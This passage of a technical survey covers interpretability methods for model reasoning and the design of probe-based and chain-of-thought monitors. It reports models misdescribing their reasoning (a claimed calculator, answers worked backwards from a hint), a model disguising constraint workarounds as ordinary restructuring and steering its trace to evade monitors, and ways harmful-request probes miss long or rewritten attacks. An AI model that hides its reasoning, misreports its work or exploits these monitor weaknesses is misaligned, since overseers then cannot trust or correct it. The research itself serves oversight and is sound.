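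Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, try to isolate what each step adds. Their encoder, a small language model, reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and produces a sparse list of features. A decoder then has to rebuild the text of the current step from the earlier text and these features. Since the decoder can already see the earlier text, the features have to carry only the new information. Training minimises

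L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | earlier text, features) + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where T is the number of tokens in the step, and λ adjusts itself until the sum of the activations is close to a chosen target.

They then trained classifiers to predict properties of a step from its features. The table's baseline uses no features, and the token-level row combines an ordinary autoencoder's features over the whole step. Length error and first-token perplexity are for GSM8K, and lower is better for both.

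| Features | Correct step, GSM8K | Correct step, MATH-500 | Logical step, MATH-500 | Length error | First-token perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Token-level | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 | 61.6 |
| Step-level, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step-level, Llama-3.2-1B | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The step-level features are better than the token-level ones at predicting whether a step is logical, but on MATH-500 they are no better at predicting whether it is correct. Their clearest advantage is in predicting a step's length and first word, which is unsurprising because the decoder needs both to rebuild the text. Learning features from whole steps therefore doesn't remove information about wording.

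The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a step and its context contain information about whether the step is correct, which a reader might also find in the text. They infer that language models have some of this information before they write the step, but the experiment cannot show this because the encoder reads the finished step. A classifier that used only each step's length and first word would show how much of the gain over the baseline comes from wording.

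## Looking for the intermediate results of a computation

Ma and colleagues tested features that might signal reasoning on any question. A more modest approach is to take one question and work out what a model would have to compute to answer it. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, a model must first identify Texas and then its capital, Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a researcher can look for Texas in the activations, replace it with another state, and see whether the answer changes to that state's capital.

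The right answer alone would not show that the model took both steps, because it could have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin, as with "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a question whose intermediate result appears in neither the question nor the answer.
2. Check that the model answers correctly without writing any steps.
3. Look for the intermediate result in the activations.
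4. Replace it with a counterpart, such as California for Texas, without changing the prompt.
5. Check whether the model now gives the answer that follows from the replacement, in this case Sacramento.

The last step makes the test strict because many disturbances could stop the model from answering "Austin", but very few would make it answer "Sacramento". The prompt stays the same, so its format and vocabulary cannot explain the change.

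### Finding "Texas"

One way to find Texas is with a probe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) builds probes by averaging the activations over prompts that imply the same unspoken concept, then subtracting the average over all the concepts studied. For Texas, the prompts could mention Houston, the Alamo or the Rio Grande, and ask about the state's governor, flag or size. The prompts need varied clues and questions because a probe built only from prompts that mention Dallas and ask for the capital could detect "Dallas" or "Austin" instead of "Texas".

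Another method, the logit lens, uses the model's output vectors to score possible next tokens from an earlier layer's activation, as if that layer were the last. If "Texas" scores highly in the middle layers and "Austin" only near the end, the order fits a two-step computation.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a concept along the same direction, which is often wrong in early layers. Suppose a middle layer represents Texas as (3, 0), but the output vector for "Texas" is (0, 1). The score is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and the lens misses it. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change at layer l affects the final activation at the same position and later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives the Jacobian lens:

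Jₗ = average of ∂h_final/∂hₗ  and  scores = W · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, W contains the output vectors and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If the later layers swap the two numbers in the example, Jₗ also swaps them, turning (3, 0) into (0, 3). The score for "Texas" before rescaling is 3.

A third method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip intermediate results and show the answer, so it would be more likely to show "Austin" than "Texas". The basic Jacobian lens covers only single-token concepts, so it too could miss an intermediate result, such as the state New Hampshire.

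Averaging can also hide a concept. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the lens favours "coherent features", roughly directions along which a small change grows consistently as it passes through the network. The lens may therefore miss an intermediate result that the model uses differently in each context.

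### Tracing the steps

Finding Texas among a model's intermediate results does not show how it is connected to Dallas or Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. It uses attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the answer. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method on a smaller model with 18 layers.

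The researchers first build a replacement model by training a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the perceptron modules instead of its own input. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones, remove the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

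In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route and the shortcut both operate.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something else.

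They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

Suppressing Dallas shows that Texas depends on the city in the prompt, and the swap shows that the answer can depend on the state. Neither experiment shows how much the route through the state and the shortcut each normally contribute. The researchers suppressed Texas more than was needed to remove it, so the route through the new state may have overpowered a shortcut that usually matters a lot. Labeling the computation "reasoning" or "recall" would hide the fact that the model has both routes.

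Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models answering multi-hop questions sometimes, but not always, recall two facts in sequence. Biran and colleagues had also found that a model can identify the entity that links the two facts and still fail, because the second step starts too late in the network. If an investigator finds Texas represented inside a model that gives the wrong answer, this may be why.

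### Swaps across many questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such swaps work beyond a few chosen examples. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

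If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", replacing it with the direction for "ant" would insert some of the answer "6". The swap could then succeed without a second step in the computation. To check for this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at various layers. Swapping the intermediate result took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the intermediate result before computing the answer.

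Another check is to ask different questions about the same concept. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked for. If the "China" direction simply promoted "Beijing", it would have done so whatever the question. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

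The same study shows why an accurate probe can be misleading. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues split each probe direction into two parts, one made from up to 25 of the lens's word directions and the other containing the remainder. They then swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer given |
|---|---|
| The lens's direction for the word | 60% |
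| Part of the probe made from word directions | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The first part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the probe direction's variance but had most of the effect on the answer. A probe for Texas could therefore be very accurate while mainly reading information that has little influence on the answer. The comparison favours the word directions, because the researchers defined them by their effect on the model's output. It's still good evidence that how well a probe detects an intermediate result is a poor guide to how much the model relies on what the probe detects.

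### Arithmetic done and arithmetic claimed

Arithmetic suits this approach because anyone can work out the intermediate results. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", a model working from left to right would compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that these values affected the result at the same depths in patching experiments.

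A model can also reach the right answer by a method researchers don't expect. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A researcher who looked only for the carried 1 might have found nothing and concluded that the model had memorised the sum.

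The features for the last digit were also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they helped predict the publication year, 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which ends in 8, as 18 does. A stored answer to "36 + 59" could not explain this, so the model seems to have a procedure it can apply to different numbers in different settings.

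Lindsey and colleagues also compared calculations that the model wrote out. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think it guessed, but they acknowledge their method could have missed something.

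In another version, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one. A misleading suggestion did not have this effect on the square root problem, where the model always ended with the correct result.

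The model used 0.8 as an intermediate result in the next step, but got it from the suggested answer instead of the cosine. Swapping the 0.8 for another value would probably have changed the final answer, just as swapping Texas did. To show that a calculation is genuine, a researcher therefore also has to change what should determine the intermediate result. For example, changing Dallas to Oakland should change the intermediate result from Texas to California.

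The square root example also shows that reasoning depends on recall. The model has probably memorised that the square root of 64 is 8, just as it has memorised that Dallas is in Texas. The computation counts as reasoning because the model selects and combines stored facts to fit the question.

### Copying whole activations

Activation patching lets a researcher intervene without first identifying the intermediate result. If an activation copied from the Oakland prompt makes the model answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt, it contains something that determines the answer. But that could be the city (Oakland), the state (California) or the answer (Sacramento). Repeating the test at different layers and positions can narrow down which it is.

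Mehrafarin and Konstas patched activations from chain-of-thought runs into runs where the model answered without writing out steps. On average, 17% of LLaMA's activations and 28% of Qwen's led to the correct answer. For some questions, activations from a chain that ended with a wrong answer could lead to the right one. In one arithmetic problem, the model answered −40 without steps and 80 with them. When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned its activation towards the direction they had built for that problem, it wrote four short lines and gave the correct answer, 48.

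They also checked whether position in the chain explained the results, since activations from earlier positions succeeded more often. When they shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, their probes' average AUROC fell to 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen, close to chance. Position alone therefore does not explain the results.

How successful and failed activations differ depends on the type of question. If the correct answer to a logic question is "True", the successful activations are the ones that make the model answer "True", and many of the failed ones make it answer "False". A direction built from the difference will mostly push the model towards "True", whether or not it contains any reasoning. On the Boolean expressions task, such directions raised LLaMA's accuracy from 58% to 100%, and the model wrote about three tokens per question. Averaging the directions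 over a task with both answers would largely cancel this push, and the averaged direction gave 54% accuracy.

Arithmetic needs a different explanation. After the intervention, LLaMA wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on a task with longer arithmetic expressions, including intermediate calculations. These were also the only tasks on which the averaged direction raised accuracy by more than ten points, from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on the longer expressions. The direction may work partly by making the model start a worked solution, as "Let" did in the experiments by He and colleagues.

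Patching thus shows that the copied activations can influence the answer, but not which intermediate result they contain or whether the model used them in the original chain. For the arithmetic problems, a researcher could test this by swapping a particular value, such as 21 in the earlier expression, and seeing whether the final answer changes to match.

### Present but unused

A model may represent an intermediate result without using it for the answer. The features for Texas would probably be active in many sentences about Dallas, including a question about which river runs through the city. Finding these features shows that the information is available, but the model may have retrieved it only because "Dallas" and "Texas" often appear together.

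Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the difference with eight short passages. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or say whether the language changed partway through. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the famous author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

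The model must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish. The swap showed that it didn't use this particular representation to do so. An unsuccessful swap therefore can't show that the model ignores a piece of information altogether.

If swapping Texas for California left the answer at "Austin", there would be at least three possible explanations. The model might use the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, it might have another representation of Texas, or the swap might have been too weak. To test for the shortcut, a researcher could replace the Dallas features with those for Oakland while holding Texas at its original value. An answer of "Sacramento" would mean the city can determine the answer without going through this representation of the state. To test the other two explanations, the researcher could swap the whole probe direction or repeat the swap at greater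 strength.

Failing to find an intermediate result is also inconclusive. In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of equal length. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no character counts appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the counts did appear, and it answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65", but the same replacement did not affect where it broke the lines when it continued the text.

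Gurnee and colleagues think that models use these word-like representations for flexible reasoning and do routine work in other ways. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that a model prevented from using them still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more advanced abilities. This result supports the general pattern but does not show whether the model needed such a representation for any particular question.

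### What the method can miss

A successful swap is stronger evidence about how a model reached an answer than anything in the model's wording, because it tests a specific step. But the researcher first has to know which step to test. Texas is the only sensible step between Dallas and Austin, whereas a proof or a legal argument may have many possible routes, and the model could use one that the researcher hasn't considered.

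Attribution graphs can reveal a computation that nobody predicted, such as the two-part addition of 36 and 59. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what happens in the model. Because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them, it could not show why the model attended to the suggested answer in the cosine problem. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it.

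The evidence from medical questions is less clear. For a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, a symptom of another diagnosis it had represented. For a patient with fatigue and swollen ankles, it suggested asking about chest pain. That question would help distinguish between two heart conditions, but the graph did not show whether the model had compared them.

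Researchers can also find features that a model uses even if they do not know what the features represent. In *Beyond Dense States*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that replaces written steps with internal vectors and computes each vector partly from a few sparse features. Removing some of the most active features reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by up to 16.5%. But the researchers have not systematically identified what the features mean, so nobody could predict how the answer should change if one feature replaced another.

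A map of connections can look causal even when nobody has intervened on the model. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) fitted a graph to features from GPT-2 Medium. They report that removing features ranked as important in the graph had over five times the effect of removing random ones. But they calculated these effects within the fitted graph and did not change the model's activations or check its answers. In the Dallas example, this would be like drawing an arrow from Texas to Austin, then deleting Texas from the drawing without testing whether the model still answers "Austin".

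## Using probes and features to monitor reasoning

Attribution graphs take so long to study that nobody can trace every answer a model gives. A monitor is a faster detector that runs on every response. It computes a score from the text or the activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A monitor that works well for one purpose can be useless for another, because each purpose requires detecting a different event.

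### Choosing what to detect

A monitor can save computation by stopping a trace once the answer has settled. Forced answers supply the labels. Stopping too late wastes some tokens, while stopping too early cuts off work the model needed, so the answer may be wrong. Boppana and Scalena and their colleagues built their probes for this use.

A monitor can also flag answers that didn't depend on the written reasoning, so that nobody mistakes the trace for the reason behind the answer. A flagged answer may still be correct. The label applies to the whole response, and it should require that the model gives the same answer in nearly every attempt without a trace and keeps it when an experimenter alters the calculations in the trace. A probe that detects when the model has settled on an answer can't identify these responses, because the model eventually settles in nearly every trace, including those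 in which it needed every step.

It is harder to detect computation that the text does not show. Suppose the problem about Janet's ducks comes with a note that a colleague got 20. If the model answers 20 with the note and 18 without it, but never mentions the note, the trace omits something that affected the answer. Experimenters can create labeled examples by adding such notes to problems. Each label has to record whether the note changed the answer. Otherwise, the probe will learn to detect the note itself and will flag examples even when the model ignored it.

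### Setting the threshold

After choosing the event, the developer of a monitor has to:

1. Collect responses from the traffic that the monitor will read, label them, and keep separate sets for training, choosing the threshold and final testing.
2. Choose the threshold that best balances misses against false alarms.
3. Check whether the scores match how often the event occurs.
4. Measure misses, false alarms and delay on the test set at that threshold.
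5. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt format or the traffic changes.

Correctness labels can be wrong when a token limit cuts answers off. When Kirin allowed a model 224 tokens per GSM8K answer, 60.6% of the answers were counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the responses with a readable final answer were counted as correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token run would partly predict which answers run out of tokens.

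The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimises

E = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight wᵢ is 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Suppose one threshold misses 4% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary requests, while a higher one misses 10% and flags 0.2%. Ignoring the harmless lookalikes, the weighted errors are (5 × 4 + 50 × 1)/55, or about 1.3%, and (5 × 10 + 50 × 0.2)/55, or about 1.1%. The higher threshold is better by this measure, although it misses more than twice as many attacks.

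To check whether a probe is calibrated, researchers group held-out responses by score and compare each group's average score with the share that contains the event. A probe often fails this check in use because the event was much more common in its training data than in real traffic. If the responses are otherwise similar, a simple correction is

corrected odds = probe's odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

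where π is the event's frequency in real traffic, π₀ is its frequency in the training data, and the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). A score of 0.9 means odds of 9. If half the training examples contained the event but only 2% of real responses do, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18. The probability is then about 16%.

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, a 200-step trace has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, but developers have to count false alarms per response to measure it. Scalena and colleagues' probe waits for two positive predictions in a row, which should reduce false alarms but adds some delay. Developers should report the miss rate alongside the delay,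 because the median delay excludes any difficult traces on which the monitor never fires.

Retesting after a model update may show that the old probe still works. Kirin found that probes trained on one version of a looped model worked on closely related versions without retraining. But even a probe that still ranks responses well may need a new threshold.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can have low error rates and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it detects 90% of the responses that contain an event and flags 5% of the others. If the event occurs in 2% of responses, 1,000 responses contain 20 events, and the monitor finds 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980 responses. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are right, or about 27%. This share is the monitor's precision,

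precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

where s is the sensitivity (the share of events detected), f is the false-alarm rate and π is the event's frequency. The table gives the precision of monitors with 90% sensitivity.

| Event's frequency | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 90% |
| 0.063% | 1% | 5% | 22% |

Low precision is less of a problem for common events. Performative reasoning may be common on easy questions, since the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 41% of R1's MMLU traces.

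The frequency in the last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 GPT-6 Astra responses for actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as disabling a monitoring system. The monitor can miss such actions or flag harmless ones, so the true number may be higher or lower. If the true number is 34, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 31 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms. OpenAI has a higher severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Its monitor has assigned that level only by mistake or in synthetic tests.

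Rare events also make error rates hard to measure. If an event occurs in 2% of responses, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 events. If the monitor catches 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Even if it raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary responses, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%. Developers can plant more events to measure sensitivity, but planted events may be easier to detect than natural ones.

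Checking each alarm with a second test raises precision but lowers sensitivity. If the second test has the same error rates as the monitor and makes independent mistakes, it keeps about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones. Precision rises to 87%, and sensitivity falls to 81%. For a reasoning monitor, the second test could use an edited question or a set of forced answers. Two detectors that read the same activations would probably share some mistakes, so combining them would help less.

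### What long inputs broke in Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues' work informed the probes that Google uses in public versions of Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens in which a harmful request came before, after or between large collections of code. They applied their probes to prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to its reasoning, but long reasoning traces could cause the same problems as long prompts.

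The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed and the share of ordinary long prompts it flagged. The rewritten attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
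| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest average over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Highest single tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |

The linear probe failed because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 40 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of a million. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but in a prompt that long, the combined weight of the other tokens can still be greater.

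To repair this, Kramár and colleagues had the probe calculate an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens,

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ

where j runs over the ten tokens ending at position t, αⱼ is a token's attention weight and vⱼ is its score. The probe then takes the highest v̄ₜ in the prompt, so harmless text elsewhere no longer dilutes the signal. This cut missed long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long training prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts did slightly better, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

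Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. The probe in the last row adds up the highest token score from each of 20 scoring directions, or heads. It flagged every long attack, but also 82.1% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones. Kramár and colleagues set its threshold using only short prompts. They deliberately chose thresholds on different kinds of data from the test sets, but a team preparing a monitor for use should choose them using prompts of every expected length.

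A better way of combining tokens fixed the problem with length, but the windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42.5% of the rewritten attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the probe alone for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A reasoning monitor could likewise use a probe to select which traces get a slower check.

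### Sparse features as monitors

Sparse features are attractive for monitors because they are easy to inspect. If they also captured concepts more cleanly, monitors built on them should need fewer examples and work better on new inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they selected the features whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples, then trained a logistic regression on those features.

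Trying many kinds of probe and reporting the best test score would favour whichever approach had more attempts. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from ordinary methods only and then with sparse-feature probes included. When training data was plentiful, they chose a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with ordinary methods alone. Adding sparse-feature probes didn't meaningfully improve performance with few examples or when one group was much larger. In a direct comparison, sparse-feature probes didn't do better with incorrect training labels either.

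Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse-feature probes often did worse than ordinary ones on eight tasks with changed test inputs. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" classified English texts with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French, because the feature was inactive on the French phrase. The features that failed Ma and colleagues' paraphrase test had a similar weakness.

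A weak comparison can make sparse features look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse-feature probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks when the sparse-feature probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text and the ordinary probes used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods included an attention probe that could use the whole text.

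Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new datasets that disguised the requests in new ways. Probes using about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on new data when they read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. Partly because of this work, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

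Work from 2026 mostly supports these conclusions:

- *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data in which the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.974 for ordinary probes and about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder.
- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders still do well at detecting concepts when some of their core parts stay at random values. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.
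- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces autoencoders that beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark, but improve only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

Ordinary probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026). Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the training texts combine only concepts 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. A probe can detect concept 1 perfectly in these texts by checking whether the activation's first number is positive. But a text with concept 1 at strength 1 and concept 3 at strength 2 has the activation (1, 0) + 2 × (−1, −1) = (−1, −2), so the probe misses concept 1.

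The proposed remedy is sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each activation to find the few directions that make it up. If strengths can't be negative, concepts 1 and 3 are the only pair that gives (−1, −2). An autoencoder's encoder has to find the combination in one fixed calculation, and in a toy experiment it failed to do so even when researchers trained it on the correct answers. It is not yet clear whether sparse coding would improve a reasoning monitor.

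For now, an ordinary probe is the better default for a monitor, and sparse features are more useful for inspecting the monitor's training data. Sparse-feature probes helped Smith and colleagues find and remove formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that separated human from AI-written text, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could reach the same conclusion with an ordinary probe by looking at the tokens it scored highest.

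### Monitors that read the chain of thought

A second language model can monitor the chain of thought by reading it. This monitor needs no access to activations, and developers can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions. But it can detect only what the monitored model has written. On easy questions, Boppana and colleagues' text monitor identified the final answer later than their probe did.

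Monitoring the text has also become harder in at least one leading model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, states that its monitorability, or how well a monitor can infer what a model did from the information it is given, has decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. In some tests the monitor had to tell whether a planted hint had influenced the answer, and in others it had to identify the steps a model had taken on a problem with few possible solutions, which is closer to detecting reasoning.

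OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean², which is the share of events the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that detects 90% of events and flags 5% of other cases would score 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The score doesn't depend on how common the event is, so it doesn't show how many alarms would be false in practice.

Monitors given only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, more of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed on longer traces but remained in two test environments, where the planted information changed Astra's answers while the trace gave a justification that seemed independent of it. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra more often acknowledged the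 planted information in its final answers, while monitors given everything generally did worse.

Some of the decline came from how the monitor judged Astra's wording. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. Text monitors, like probes, therefore need retesting after a model update.

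Astra also has more control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI told models, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters in their traces. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, a user asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace, then gave the correct answer.

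That question may have needed only recall, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long calculation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. But Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so a text monitor has less to read. OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

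Activations still exist when a trace is empty, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read them. But when there is text to read, such monitors may not work better than monitors that read the text. In Kirin's experiment, a language model fine-tuned to read the first 48 tokens predicted which answers would be correct about as well as a probe on the same tokens. Using a probe to withhold the 30% of answers that seemed least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points. When several answers to the same question were available, adding an early probe to a check of whether they agreed brought no measurable improvement.

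Training a model against any kind of monitor can weaken the monitor, because the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing the monitored behaviour.

### What to report about a monitor

Anyone who publishes or deploys a reasoning monitor should report at least the following:

- **Definition:** the event that the monitor detects, whether it applies to a step or a whole response, and a borderline case that does not count.
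- **Label source:** the edit, forced answer, person or model that produced the labels, the token limit, and the share of responses left unlabelled.
- **Text-only baseline:** the performance of word counts and of a language model fine-tuned on the same labels and text.
- **Unseen formats:** results on layouts, subjects and lengths that were absent from the training data, without changing the threshold.
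- **Paraphrase test:** how often an alarm appears or disappears when someone rewords the reasoning, and how often ordinary text with reasoning phrases sets it off.
- **Causal test:** the effect of steering or ablating the monitored direction, compared with random directions of the same size. A monitor that fails this test may still predict the event.
- **Error rates at the operating threshold:** misses, false alarms per response and delay, with the number of examples behind each figure. Precision should use the event's estimated frequency in real traffic, and the figures should name the model version to which they apply.
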